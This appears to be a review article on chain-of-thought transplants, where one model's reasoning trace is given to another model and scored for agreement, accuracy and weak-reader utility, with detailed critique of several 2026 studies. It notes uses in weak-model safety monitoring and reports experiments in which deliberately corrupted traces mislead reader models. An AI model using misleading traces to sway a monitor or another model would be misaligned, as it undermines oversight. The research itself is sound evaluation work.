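# Testing whether another model can recover the answer from a chain of thought

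## How a chain of thought is moved to another model and scored

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out intermediate working before it gives an answer. When asked how many tiles cover a floor, it first writes out a calculation of the area, tries a division and perhaps corrects a mistake, then gives the number in a short message. The working is the model's chain of thought, or trace, and the short message is its final answer. According to OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide for software developers, the trace for a single problem can run from a few hundred tokens (words or pieces of words) to tens of thousands.

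A trace is ordinary text, so an experimenter can give it to a different model and check whether that model reaches the same answer. The writer (also called the provider or sender in papers) is the model that wrote the trace, and the reader (or receiver) is the model that receives it. A transplant is the transfer of a trace from writer to reader. Answer recoverability is how often readers given the traces reach the writer's answer.

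Researchers test whether a second model can recover the answer from a trace mostly because people want to use the trace for something. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, are interested in safety monitoring, where a small, cheap model can check a large model's reasoning only if the trace contains the steps the small model needs. Aggarwal, Mishra and Awekar (2026), in *Evaluating Inter-Model Reasoning Transfer*, consider software in which one model acts on another's output, so a flaw in the first model's reasoning can cause a wrong answer from the second. Pal, Bau and Singh (2026), in *Do Explanations Generalize Across Large Reasoning Models?*, treat the trace as an explanation, which should lead a new reader to the intended conclusion. None of these uses requires the trace to be a true record of how the first model got its answer,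 which is a separate property called faithfulness.

### From the writer to the reader

The writer first answers each question in a format set by the prompt. Cheng, Chen and colleagues give the fullest account of the procedure in *Reasoning that Travels* (2026). They ask for competition-mathematics answers inside a typeset box and multiple-choice answers as a letter in brackets. They run the writer once per question and give every reader the same stored trace, so differences between readers cannot come from the text they received.

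Next the experimenter separates the trace from the final message. Reasoning models usually put their working between special markers called thinking tags, so a script can keep only the text between them. That text often contains the answer well before it ends, and a reader can copy it. Pal and colleagues therefore have another model, OpenAI's o4-mini, delete any sentence that gives the answer outright. Aggarwal and colleagues use a step-by-step prompt that makes the writer finish with a line containing its final answer, and they do not state whether they remove that line before passing the trace on. If it stays in, a reader can get a perfect score by copying it.

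Studies differ in where they put the trace in the reader's input. Cheng and colleagues, like Pal and colleagues, put it between the reader's thinking tags, in place of the reasoning the reader would have written, so the input has the same form as a problem the reader has already worked on. Aggarwal and colleagues paste the trace in as plain text under the label "Logic", add the question, and ask for the final answer "using the logic provided". Roytburg and colleagues place the trace at the start of the reader's reply and let the reader continue from the last sentence. Their main readers are Phi-3-Mini and Llama-3.2-1B, two small models with no explicit training in writing out reasoning. Plain text works with any model, but it often comes with an instruction to use the trace, which itself encourages agreement.

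All four groups give the reader the question along with the trace, so the reader may solve the problem without using the trace and match the writer's answer simply because both are correct. Withholding the question would make the test stricter, because the reader could then use only what the trace contains, though a trace that restates the question would reveal much of it.

The last choice is whether the reader may add its own reasoning before answering. In a forced answer, the experimenter closes the reasoning and makes the reader answer at once. Cheng and colleagues do this with the cue "Based on the reasoning so far, the final answer is". In free continuation, they let the reader add as much reasoning as it generates before they supply the cue. Either way, they run the reader five times and take the majority answer. A forced answer measures what a reader can get from the text alone, while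 free continuation measures whether the text helps a reader that can continue reasoning. Roytburg and colleagues combine the two by letting the reader continue for up to 1,024 tokens and forcing an answer if it hasn't given one.

| Study | Models | Tasks | What the main score counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggarwal and colleagues | 4 writers, 7 readers | School arithmetic, word problems, science and commonsense multiple choice | Matches between reader and writer |
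| Cheng and colleagues | 3 writers, 4 weaker readers | Competition mathematics (AIME), hard multiple choice (MMLU-Pro), logic-grid puzzles (ZebraLogic) | Correct answers by the reader |
| Roytburg and colleagues | 12 writers, 2 main readers | Competition mathematics (MATH), graduate science (GPQA), law-school admission questions (LSAT) | Correct answers by the reader, across partial traces |
| Pal and colleagues | 5 models in both roles | Medical calculations, guessing an instruction from examples | Matches among models that share a trace, and correct answers |

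### Agreement, accuracy and the no-trace baseline

For each question, let *g* be the true answer, *w* the writer's answer, *r* the reader's answer with the trace, and *b* the reader's answer without it. Three quantities follow:

- Agreement is the share of all questions on which *r* = *w*, whether or not *w* is right.
- Accuracy is the share on which *r* = *g*.
- The no-trace baseline is either of these shares with *b* in place of *r*.

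Agreement and accuracy can move in opposite directions. Suppose the question is "Maya buys 4 packs of 6 pencils and gives 5 pencils away. How many does she have left?" The correct answer is 4 × 6 − 5 = 19, but the writer multiplies incorrectly. Its trace reads "Four packs of six make 26 pencils. She gives away 5, so subtract 5 from 26", and its final answer is 21. Without the trace, a reader answers 19. When the experimenter gives the reader this trace and forces an answer, the reader subtracts 5 from 26 and answers 21. On this question, the trace has raised agreement with the writer from 0 to 1 and lowered accuracy from 1 to 0. Another reader might redo the multiplication and correctly answer 19, disagreeing with the writer.

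Accuracy measures whether a trace helps, and agreement measures whether it passes on the writer's conclusion, right or wrong. The two measures are the same when the writer is right. Roytburg and colleagues score only traces that led to a correct answer, so their accuracy figures are also agreement figures.

Sharing a trace can raise agreement between models much more than accuracy. On 100 medical calculations, Pal and colleagues found that shared traces raised the rate at which pairs of models gave the same answer from 25% to as much as 66%, while average accuracy rose from 29% with an empty trace to about 40% at best. Their measure of agreement, which they call consistency, counts matches between any two models given the same trace, so it isn't quite agreement with the model that wrote the trace. A poor trace can also lower accuracy. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b solved 45% of the problems with an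 empty trace and 24% with the trace of a much smaller Nvidia model.

Cheng and colleagues report accuracy, which was nearly the same for readers given complete traces as for the writers of those traces. The average gap was 0.17 percentage points on AIME, 0.46 on MMLU-Pro and 3.63 on ZebraLogic. Two models can have similar accuracy without agreeing, since each could get 70% right on different questions. But the weakest reader, Qwen3-0.6B, solves about 16% of the AIME problems with its own reasoning, while the writers solve 70% to 84%. To come that close to the writers' accuracy, it must be getting most of its answers from the trace.

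A high score means little without a baseline. Aggarwal and colleagues found that the small model Gemma2-2B, when given a trace, gave the same answer as the model that wrote it on 96% of school arithmetic questions and 89% of science questions. Without a trace, it got 40 of 833 arithmetic questions right (5%) and 524 of 757 science questions (69%). The arithmetic score is therefore much better evidence that the trace affected the answers. The baseline can't simply be subtracted from the agreement score, because it covers only questions that all four trace-writing models got right, while the agreement score covers the whole set. But the contrast between arithmetic and science is far too large for this to change the conclusion.

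Baselines also differ in how much they let the reader reason. Pal and colleagues leave the thinking section empty and make the reader answer directly, whereas the 16% for Qwen3-0.6B comes from a reader that could reason at length. A trace will look more useful when compared with an empty thinking section than with the reader's own reasoning.

### Whole traces and prefixes

If a reader succeeds with a whole trace, this shows that the text is enough to recover the answer, but not which part the reader needed. The answer is also most likely to be stated outright at the end of the trace. So researchers supply only the first part of the trace, called a prefix, then lengthen it step by step and record when the reader starts to succeed.

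Cheng and colleagues divide each trace into ten segments of roughly equal length, keeping sentences whole where they can. Their prefixes grow one segment at a time, from an empty baseline to the full trace. Roytburg and colleagues cut after every third sentence and plot the reader's accuracy against the percentage of the trace supplied. Their main score, first-order transfer utility, is the average height of that curve, so it is high when readers succeed from early prefixes onward. Second-order transfer utility measures how evenly the points where readers first succeed are spread along the trace. It is low when those points bunch together, for instance because the writer put everything important in the last few lines.

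Forced answers and free continuation also give different results when the reader gets only a prefix of the trace. If the reader gets only the first sentence of the pencil trace, "Four packs of six make 26 pencils", free continuation lets it write out the subtraction and arrive at 21. A forced answer requires it to do the remaining step without writing anything down, which is trivial here but nearly impossible in a competition problem. Cheng and colleagues found a similar pattern. On AIME and ZebraLogic, forced answers stayed poor until the prefix included most of the trace, while free continuation often did better with partial traces. On MMLU-Pro, free continuation was already strong with no prefix at all, which reflects the readers' own ability. Because each trace is divided into only ten segments, Cheng and colleagues treat the cut at which a reader first succeeds as a coarse measure.

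### False disagreement

A script compares the answers and normally marks the reader wrong if it cannot find or parse the reader's answer. On ZebraLogic puzzles, the reader must fill in a structured table of who lives in which house with which attributes, and one missing or malformed field makes the whole answer count as wrong. Cheng and colleagues roughly checked the 3.63-point gap on these puzzles and concluded that formatting errors caused part of it.

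Roytburg and colleagues report that, even after forcing, the script found no answer in 14.8% of Phi-3-Mini's attempts on the LSAT questions, compared with 0.04% on MATH. Llama-3.2-1B needed a forced answer in about 98% of its attempts on GPQA and LSAT, so free continuation alone rarely yielded a usable answer from that reader. Leaving out Phi-3-Mini's unreadable attempts hardly changed the ranking of the writers (the rank correlation was at least 0.94 on every task), which is more reassuring about the ranking than about the absolute scores.

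Two results in Aggarwal and colleagues' data also look like cases where the script failed to read a model's answers, though they don't diagnose the problem. With traces, Mistral-7B agreed with the models that wrote them on 97% of arithmetic questions but only 42% of science and 33% of commonsense questions, where no other reader fell below 77%. Yet without a trace it answered 581 of 757 science questions correctly, and it would be odd for a sound explanation to make a model that much worse. Gemma3-12B, without a trace, got only 50 of the same 757 questions right. Each question has four options, so blind guessing would get about 189. Ignorance doesn't produce a score that far below chance, but an answer format the script failed to read easily could. If so, some of the 95% of science errors that traces "repaired" for Gemma were never errors of reasoning.

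Exact matching can miss correct free-text answers, because two correct answers may share no words. When the task is to guess an instruction, Pal and colleagues use BERTScore, a graded measure of how close two texts are in meaning. BERTScore values are not directly comparable to exact-match scores for numerical answers.

Chance also affects the score. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the writer's answer is one of several it might have given. On the medical calculations, Pal and colleagues compared each model's answers under random sampling with its answers when it always took the likeliest next word, and the two matched only 20% to 50% of the time. If the writer could easily have given a different answer to a question, a mismatch on that question is weak evidence of a failing in the reader.

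### Which models researchers can test

The experimenter needs the writer's raw trace, and the developers of the best-known closed models do not release it. As of mid-2026, OpenAI offers only an optional summary of its models' reasoning; OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* gives safety as the reason. Software developers can carry the reasoning from one request to the next in encrypted form, but they cannot read it or cut it into prefixes. Anthropic describes the visible thinking text of its Claude models as "never the raw chain of thought". The text is a summary, which many of the models omit by default. An earlier edition of the documentation, Anthropic's *Extended thinking*, adds that a different model writes the summaries. At that time, Claude Sonnet 3.7 still returned its full reasoning, and customers who needed the same from Claude 4 models had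 to ask the sales team. Roytburg and colleagues report that Google's Gemini 3 Flash also returns only summaries.

They left Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet out of their study for that reason. The decision seems right, because a summarizer may have dropped a muddled detour or put the conclusion first. If another model recovered the answer from the summary, nobody could tell how much of the score was due to the model that wrote the original chain of thought.

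Published experiments therefore use open-weight models, because anyone with enough hardware can download them, run them and read their traces. OpenAI's gpt-oss models are also open-weight. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how services that run these models should return the raw text, which OpenAI's own hosted models do not offer. The largest writers in Roytburg and colleagues' study are DeepSeek-R1, Kimi-K2-Thinking and gpt-oss-120b. The restriction applies only to the writer, so a closed model could still serve as a reader if the experimenter pastes in the trace as plain text.

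## The case that agreement shows the text carries the reasoning

In *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*, Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026) give an example of a step that could help a second model solve a problem it otherwise could not. A 1989 question from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, asks for the square root of 31 × 30 × 29 × 28 + 1. Multiplying the numbers out is slow. The helpful step is the identity *n*(*n* + 1)(*n* + 2)(*n* + 3) + 1 = (*n*² + 3*n* + 1)², which holds for any whole number *n*. Setting *n* to 28 gives the answer, 784 + 84 + 1 = 869. Someone can use this identity even if they would never have found it themselves.

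Steps of this kind are the reason to take agreement seriously. If a trace helped its writer only because certain phrases happened to trigger useful computation in that model, or through some other peculiarity of it, there would be no particular reason to expect a model with different weights to benefit. So if several different models switch to the writer's answer when given the trace, the simplest explanation is that the words contain information about the problem. This is a claim only about the text, since the writer might have reached 869 in some other way and the identity would still work.

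Bachmann and colleagues' results support this view. They define the potential of a prefix as the probability that a model reaches the correct answer when it continues from that prefix, and they estimate it by running many continuations. When they gave the small model Qwen3-0.6B prefixes from stronger models on AIME problems, the first 20% of a trace was enough to raise its accuracy significantly, and it solved problems it had previously failed. Traces from Qwen3-32B, a larger model in the same family, helped most. *CoT-X* (2025) also reports an advantage within model families. Traces from OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b helped too, although they look very different from Qwen's.

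A reader that improves after seeing a fifth of the trace is less likely to be copying a conclusion. It still could be, because reasoning models sometimes find the right answer early and then explore worse ones. The same paper shows that a correct trace may contain no reasoning to pass on. For 20% of Qwen2.5-1.5B's correct traces on hard AIME problems, the potential stayed near zero until the very end and then rose sharply. Bachmann and colleagues attribute nearly all such late jumps to lucky guesses. A reader that agrees with the writer after seeing one of these traces in full would only be repeating the guess.

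### Agreement after the answer is removed

Pal and colleagues hold that a good explanation "should be learnable" by another agent. They tested five models: Nvidia's NRR (1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model), OpenThinker (7 billion), gpt-oss-20b (20 billion), and QwQ and DAPO (32 billion each). The models worked on 100 medical calculations from MedCalc-Bench and 100 problems from Instruction Induction, where a model sees example inputs and outputs and must work out the instruction behind them. The researchers added 12 instructions of their own to the second set. One is to find the zodiac animal in a list and give the square of its position in the zodiac.

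Each model answered under four conditions: with an empty thinking section, with its own trace, with a trace from one of the other models, and with an ensemble trace that several models had composed. The researchers ran each condition with a trace twice, once with the full text and once after o4-mini had deleted the sentences that gave the answer. The table shows the percentage of medical calculations each model answered correctly with those sentences deleted.

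| Trace supplied | NRR | OpenThinker | gpt-oss-20b | QwQ | DAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 18 | 45 | 36 | 38 |
| Reader's own | 14 | 24 | 43 | 38 | 41 |
| From NRR | 14 | 15 | 24 | 30 | 34 |
| From OpenThinker | 21 | 24 | 26 | 26 | 25 |
| From gpt-oss-20b | 26 | 44 | 43 | 40 | 44 |
| From QwQ | 34 | 37 | 39 | 38 | 37 |
| From DAPO | 31 | 40 | 39 | 40 | 41 |

The five readers score between 10% and 45% without a trace. When given OpenThinker's traces, they all score between 21% and 26%, close to OpenThinker's own 24%, so the weak readers improve and the strong ones get worse. This convergence is to be expected if the trace largely determines the answer, and is hard to explain if readers mostly ignore the trace and solve the problem themselves.

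Deleting the answer sentences substantially lowered the accuracy of NRR, the smallest reader. With full traces from gpt-oss-20b, it got 39% right, compared with 26% after the deletions and 10% with no trace, so nearly half of its gain depended on text that o4-mini removed. OpenThinker scored 40% with the full traces and 44% without the answers, but with 100 problems, a difference of four points could easily be chance. The deletions also leave in the steps just before the answer, so in a medical calculation the reader may need to do only a single division.

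On the medical problems, agreement between pairs of models rose from 25% without a trace to as much as 66% with one, which is consistent with the text carrying the reasoning. On Instruction Induction, it rose only from 54% to 62%. This is much weaker evidence, because the models already agreed fairly well without a trace and the score measures similarity in meaning, so two vaguely similar instructions get partial credit.

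Agreement was also higher in pairs that included the model that wrote the trace than in pairs of two other models. If a trace contained only facts about the problem, it should help all models of similar ability about equally. So some of a trace's effect seems to be specific to the model that wrote it, even if most of the effect carries over to other models.

A version of MedCalc-Bench with corrected answers came out after the main experiment, and Pal and colleagues found the same trends in agreement on the problems that appear in both versions. This offers limited reassurance, because agreement compares the models' answers with each other. Correcting the answer key could hardly have changed agreement, though it could have changed the accuracy figures.

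The ensemble trace is meant to be an explanation that suits more than one model. Two or more generator models each propose three continuations of up to 15 tokens. A judge model then picks the candidate to which it assigns the highest probability given the text so far. The generators continue from the chosen text, and the process repeats until the trace ends or reaches a length limit.

Ensembles generally raised agreement more than traces from a single model did. But with answers deleted, average accuracy on the medical problems was about 40% with ensemble traces, about the same as with a trace from gpt-oss-20b alone. The procedure selects sentences that are predictable to a language model, without checking whether they are true, and other language models may find it easier to continue predictable text in the same way. The extra agreement therefore doesn't show that ensemble traces contain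 more of the reasoning a problem needs.

### Agreement without better answers

Pal and colleagues found a similar gap between agreement and accuracy in reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward. They tested traces from a DeepSeek model and a Llama model on other models as this training progressed. Agreement among the models given the DeepSeek model's traces rose from 0.11 to 0.39. The DeepSeek model's own accuracy also improved, but the average accuracy of the models given its traces stayed flat. For the Llama model, all three measures rose.

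A defender of the view can accept the DeepSeek result, because a trace that produces agreement can carry content that is wrong. If training made the DeepSeek model's traces more definite, they would lead readers to one conclusion more often, whether or not it was correct. But the result does mean that a rise in agreement can't be taken as a sign that the explanations have improved. Here the extra agreement came mostly from shared errors, unless the readers had at first got different problems right and later got the same ones right.

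Pal and colleagues also asked 15 people from computer science and healthcare research to rate traces on clarity, ease of following, confidence and overall quality. The ratings correlated more closely with agreement between models than with accuracy. The researchers take this as a sign that explanations which lead models to the same conclusion are also easier for people to understand.

That would be a useful result, but the study is small and compared only four kinds of trace (those from gpt-oss-20b, those from DAPO, and those from two ensembles). According to the project's web page, ensembles got the best ratings on every criterion, but this is true of only the one that used QwQ and DAPO as generators and gpt-oss-20b as judge. That ensemble beat DAPO's traces on clarity by 0.41 points, while the other scored 0.85 points below them. So combining models doesn't reliably produce text that people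 prefer. A correlation across four kinds of trace is also weak evidence, and people may simply like tidy writing, which could also be easier for models to follow.

### Agreement on wrong answers

When the writer is right, a capable reader may reach the same answer without the trace. Aggarwal and colleagues therefore regard agreement on wrong answers as stronger evidence. A reader can't reach a wrong answer by solving the problem correctly, so if it matches the writer's mistake, the trace is the obvious explanation.

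The experiment paired four writers with seven readers, which ranged from Gemma2-2B to Llama3.1-70B. Neither model in a pair was told the other's identity, so the writer could not adapt its reasoning to the reader. The questions came from GSM8K (school arithmetic), SVAMP (short word problems), ARC (science) and CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge).

They report three scores. As before, *g* is the true answer, *w* the writer's, and *r* and *b* the reader's with and without the trace. The scores also need *c*, the reader's answer when it gets a deliberately corrupted trace:

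- Verifiability = (questions where *r* = *w*) ÷ (all questions)
- Correctability = (questions where *b* ≠ *g* and *r* = *g*) ÷ (questions where *b* ≠ *g*)
- Deceptiveness = (questions where *b* = *g* and *c* ≠ *g*) ÷ (questions where *b* = *g*)

Verifiability is the agreement score. The other two cover only questions that all four writers got right, and they show how often a good trace repairs a reader's error and how often a corrupted one causes an error. Averaged over the 28 pairs, the results in percent were:

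| Score | GSM8K | SVAMP | ARC | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verifiability (agreement) | 96.6 | 96.0 | 81.9 | 80.5 |
| Correctability (errors repaired) | 73.2 | 73.4 | 64.0 | 74.0 |
| Deceptiveness (errors caused) | 49.2 | 40.4 | 27.9 | 29.9 |

Agreement is far above chance everywhere. On CommonsenseQA, with its five options, random guessing would give 20%. Aggarwal and colleagues suggest that arithmetic scores highest because a calculation leads to a single value, while a discussion of several plausible options may leave the choice open. They also point out that most readers already know the answers to most of the science and commonsense questions, so they have less reason to adopt the writer's answer. They say they can't separate the two explanations with their data.

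Ranking the writers by agreement also gave a similar order across readers, with an average Kendall's tau of 0.64, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. This supports the view that something in the text makes a trace easy to follow, since otherwise the order might be expected to differ between readers. But there were only four writers, and one of them, Llama3.1, came last on every benchmark.

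Aggarwal and colleagues don't separately report how often readers agreed with wrong answers, but their other numbers allow a rough lower limit for arithmetic. All four writers were right on 833 GSM8K questions. If the experiment used the whole test set of 1,319, at least one writer was wrong on each of the other 486, so the writers' average error rate was at least 486 ÷ (4 × 1,319), or 9.2%. Readers disagreed with writers in only 3.4% of cases. Even if all those disagreements were over wrong answers, readers still matched the writer in at least 63% of the cases where the writer was wrong. The same calculation gives no useful limit for ARC or CommonsenseQA, where readers disagreed with writers much more often.

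Pal and colleagues' medical results support the same conclusion. With a trace, agreement between models reached 66%, while average accuracy never rose much above 40%. Two models can't both be right more often than the less accurate one is, so a pair must have given the same wrong answer on at least about a quarter of the problems. Without a trace, the models agreed on only 25% of problems, counting both right and wrong answers. Unless almost none of that 25% was agreement on correct answers, the traces increased shared errors.

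So readers do repeat writers' wrong answers, but they may not be following the reasoning. A reader that copies the last line of a trace will copy the answer whether it is right or wrong. Two models can also make the same mistake without the trace, by misreading an ambiguous question in the same way or choosing the same tempting option. If both choose at random among the four wrong options on a five-option question, they will match a quarter of the time. Ruling this out requires the reader's no-trace answers to the questions the writer got wrong, but the published no-trace results cover only questions that the writers got right.

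Agreement on wrong answers therefore shows that the reader did not simply solve the problem correctly, but the reader could still have copied the answer or made the same mistake independently.

### Corrupted traces

Deceptiveness is a better test of whether the trace changes the reader's answer, because it starts with questions that the reader gets right without help. If the reader then answers wrongly after seeing a corrupted trace, it probably wouldn't have made that mistake anyway. Aggarwal and colleagues made these traces by instructing each writer to corrupt its own reasoning. The corrupted traces overturned about half of the readers' correct answers on GSM8K and nearly a third on the two multiple-choice benchmarks.

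These averages probably understate how much a misleading trace can change a reader's answers, because DeepSeek-R1 often returned a correct trace when asked to corrupt its reasoning. It was the least misleading writer on every benchmark, and Phi4-Reasoning was the most misleading. On GSM8K, the gap between the two was 66 percentage points, compared with 35 between the most and least resistant readers. Larger readers weren't always more resistant. Phi4-14B kept its correct answers more often than Llama3.1-70B on all four benchmarks, though the Llama model is five times its size.

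A reader that resists a trace's answer, though, may still have taken in the reasoning. Suppose a trace gives 26 as the number of pencils in four packs of six. One reader may follow the steps closely, notice the bad multiplication and answer correctly, while another may copy the conclusion without checking anything. Only the second agrees with the writer, but the first has made more use of what the trace contains. And because the prompt tells readers to use the trace, some may follow it even when they have grounds to reject its logic.

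Correctability avoids this difficulty because it uses only traces that lead to correct answers. It is also a stricter agreement score, since it measures how often the reader agrees with the writer on questions the reader would otherwise get wrong. Scores of 64% to 74% would strongly support the view that traces supply something the readers lacked, provided that they didn't just copy the answer and that the scores are sound.

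### Problems with the scores

Copying is a serious possibility in this experiment, because Aggarwal and colleagues describe no step that removes the final answer from the traces. If the answer stayed in, we would expect readers that repeat the last line to score about as high as the 96.6% seen on arithmetic. On AIME problems, Cheng and colleagues found that transfer depended largely on whether the trace stated the answer. Copying can't fully explain the results, since a reader that always copied successfully would score 100% on every benchmark. But without a condition that removes the answers, we can't tell from the agreement score how much the earlier steps contributed.

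The arithmetic scores are also hard to reconcile with each other. Falcon3-10B repaired only 48.9% of its errors on GSM8K. If it did no better without a trace than Phi4-14B, which got 456 of the 833 questions right, it had at least 377 errors to repair and left more than 190 unrepaired, each a disagreement with a writer that was right. On a test set of 1,319 questions, Falcon's agreement could then be at most about 85%, yet the seven readers' agreement scores on GSM8K all lie within two points of each other, around 96.6%. Either the two scores come from different runs, prompts or ways of reading the answers, or one of them is wrong. Until that is clear, both the 96.6% and the lower limit of 63% that depends on it need some caution.

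The main problem for science questions is Gemma3-12B, whose no-trace score on ARC is far below chance. This may be because the script couldn't read its answers. If so, Correctability counts a change in formatting as a repaired error. Gemma accounts for 707 of the 1,418 no-trace answers marked wrong on ARC across all seven readers, which is half of the evidence for Correctability on that benchmark. It also has the highest Correctability there, at about 95%.

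This seems to explain a discrepancy in the paper. The summary table gives Correctability on ARC as 64.0%, and the text says the four writers range from 53.8% to 70.4%. But the writers' scores in the paper's own table average 77.5%, which is impossible if none exceeds 70.4%. The two sets of figures would make sense if one set weights every reader equally and the other weights every question equally, which gives Gemma half of the total weight. The other six readers average about 59%. For them, traces repair noticeably fewer errors on science questions than on the other benchmarks, contrary to the paper's claim that the level is similar on all four.

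The text also misdescribes the no-trace results. Gemma3-12B does not answer most ARC questions correctly, and Phi4-14B answers 55% of GSM8K questions correctly, although the text says that every reader gets most ARC questions right and most GSM8K questions wrong. Even 55% is low for school arithmetic, which suggests that readers had to answer without writing out any working. In that case, some of the errors that traces "repaired" are ones the reader could have avoided by reasoning for itself.

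At least one of these problems may make the case look weaker than it is. Mistral-7B's agreement collapsed on the original multiple-choice questions and again on newly written ones, so the cause is probably systematic. If it is a formatting failure, the published averages are too low. Without Mistral, average agreement rises from 82% to about 89% on ARC and from 80.5% to about 88% on CommonsenseQA. This removes roughly half of the gap between arithmetic and multiple choice, and much of the evidence that a trace conveys its conclusion more reliably in arithmetic than elsewhere.

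## The case for using a weaker reader

Suppose there are two traces for the AIME question about the square root of 31 × 30 × 29 × 28 + 1. The first contains the identity that turns the expression into a square, with 28 substituted in. The second contains only the remark that the product of four consecutive whole numbers, plus one, is always a square, and that the root follows from the usual formula. A strong reader can recall the formula and reach 869 from either trace, so both get the same score, but a weak reader can reach it only from the first.

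A reader weaker than the writer needs to see steps that a strong reader would fill in on its own, so its results show how much the writer spelled out. A weaker reader also fits the uses that Roytburg and colleagues have in mind, which are safety monitoring and distillation, where a small model learns from a large one's traces. Several earlier studies asked people or a strong AI judge whether a trace was readable. That is expensive at scale, and a judge that could have solved the problem itself may not notice a missing step.

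Roytburg and colleagues want to know whether each further stretch of text helps a weak reader. Measuring brevity cannot replace this test. They point out that a trace consisting only of "the answer is 5" is as short as possible and never repeats itself or changes direction, but contains no reasoning.

### First-order and second-order transfer utility

Their data set has 84,396 traces, one from each of the 12 writers on each of 7,033 questions (5,000 from MATH, 448 from GPQA and 1,585 from the LSAT). Without help, the two main readers, Phi-3-Mini with 3.8 billion parameters and Llama-3.2-1B with about one billion, get only 20% to 27% right on any of the three tasks. That is about chance on GPQA, where each question has four options.

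The researchers sort the prefixes of each trace into 50 bins according to how much of the trace they contain (up to 2%, up to 4% and so on, up to 100%). Let *a*(*x*) be the share of a writer's traces on which the reader answers correctly from a prefix in bin *x*. First-order transfer utility is the mean of this share over all bins:

- First-order utility = Σ *a*(*x*) ÷ 50

For second-order utility, let *h*(*x*) be the share of traces on which the first correct answer comes in bin *x*, leaving out traces the reader never gets right. The score is the entropy of *h*, a standard measure of how spread out a distribution is, divided by the largest value it could have:

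- Second-order utility = −Σ *h*(*x*) log *h*(*x*) ÷ log 50

This score is 0 if all first successes fall in the same bin and 1 if they are spread evenly over all bins. Roytburg and colleagues calculate both scores for each reader, then average across the two readers.

A small example with five bins and four traces per writer shows how the scores work. The reader first succeeds 20%, 60%, 80% and 100% of the way through writer A's four traces, respectively, and 80% of the way through each of writer B's. Once it succeeds on a trace, it stays correct for the rest of that trace.

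| Share of traces answered correctly | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writer A | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Writer B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Writer A's first-order utility is 2.75 ÷ 5 = 0.55, and writer B's is 2 ÷ 5 = 0.40. Writer A's first successes fall equally in four of the five bins, so its second-order utility is log 4 ÷ log 5 = 0.86. Writer B's is 0. Second-order utility is meant to detect writers that give the answer in their first sentence every time. Such a writer could score 1 on first-order utility, but it would also score 0 on second-order utility.

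Second-order utility has its own weakness and is less informative than first-order utility. It depends heavily on trace length, with a rank correlation of −0.91, so the writers with the longest traces have nearly the lowest scores. The method itself probably causes part of this correlation. The first cut comes after three sentences, which is 2% of the way through a 150-sentence trace, so any question the reader can answer or guess unaided will tend to land in the first bin. In traces of 15 to 30 sentences, the first cut falls between 10% and 20%, so the same unaided successes are spread over several bins and the score goes up.

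### Accuracy, length and utility

The table gives averages over the three tasks for eight of the 12 writers.

| Writer | Accuracy (%) | Trace length (tokens) | First-order utility (%) | Rank in utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 70 | 4,312 | 61.2 | 1 |
| OpenReasoning-32B | 58 | 5,716 | 60.3 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70 | 4,767 | 56.9 | 3 |
| QwQ-32B | 51 | 3,783 | 52.5 | 4 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 49 | 686 | 45.1 | 7 |
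| gpt-oss-20b | 76 | 2,141 | 43.6 | 9 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 81 | 1,462 | 43.0 | 11 |
| Magistral-Small | 62 | 960 | 41.8 | 12 |

The most accurate writer, gpt-oss-120b, ranks second to last in utility. Roytburg and colleagues conclude more generally that the most capable and most concise writers produce the least useful traces for weak readers. They report a rank correlation of −0.39 between accuracy and first-order utility (−1 would mean exactly opposite rankings). But Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1, the most accurate writers after the two gpt-oss models, rank first and third in utility.

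The correlation is also weaker evidence than it appears. It pools 36 points, one for each writer on each task. On MATH, writers average 83% accuracy and 45% utility, while on GPQA they average 50% accuracy and 55% utility. This difference would produce a negative correlation even if accuracy and utility were unrelated within each task. Calculated within each task from the paper's own figures, the correlation is about −0.25 on MATH, −0.13 on GPQA and −0.06 on LSAT. With 12 writers, none of these is statistically distinguishable from zero. The published confidence interval, −0.42 to −0.36, is narrow because it reflects only the sampling of traces, so it doesn't show that the relationship would hold for other writers.

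Two features of the experiment could also make less accurate writers look more useful. The first is the limit of 8,192 tokens for each trace and answer, which probably lowered the accuracy of writers with long traces. OpenReasoning-32B averaged 6,816 tokens on GPQA and got only 29% right. The second is the choice of problems. According to the main text, the researchers scored only problems that every writer solved, but the appendix describes using all the problems that the particular writer solved. The appendix also reports 49,991 correct MATH traces in its check for stated answers, while 12 traces for each of the 1,761 problems that all writers solved would make only 21,132. If the appendix is right, a writer that solves fewer problems is scored mostly on easy ones. QwQ-32B ranks fourth in utility on MATH but solved only 40% of the problems.

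The example of gpt-oss-120b shows that high accuracy doesn't guarantee traces that weak readers can use, but there is little evidence of a general trade-off between accuracy and usefulness to weak readers.

First-order utility has a much clearer relationship with length. It is higher for longer traces within every task, with correlations of 0.83 on MATH, 0.83 on GPQA and 0.69 on LSAT. Long traces may leave out fewer steps, but their prefixes also contain more text because the cuts are percentages. On MATH, the first tenth of an average trace is about 58 tokens for gpt-oss-120b and about 447 for OpenReasoning-32B. This difference matters a great deal when comparing how helpful each writer's text is per word, but hardly at all when checking whether a writer shows its working.

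Roytburg and colleagues tried to separate utility from length by removing the part of each score that length predicts. With the tasks pooled, the new ranking still correlated with the original at 0.73. Most of this stability comes from LSAT, where the correlation is 0.80. On MATH and GPQA the correlations are only 0.41 and 0.44, too low to be statistically significant with 12 writers.

### Prefixes without the answer

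To see how much the ranking depends on copying, Roytburg and colleagues built a detector for sentences that state the answer and recalculated first-order utility from the prefixes that come before any such sentence. The new ranking correlated with the old one at 0.87 on MATH, 0.61 on GPQA and 0.92 on LSAT.

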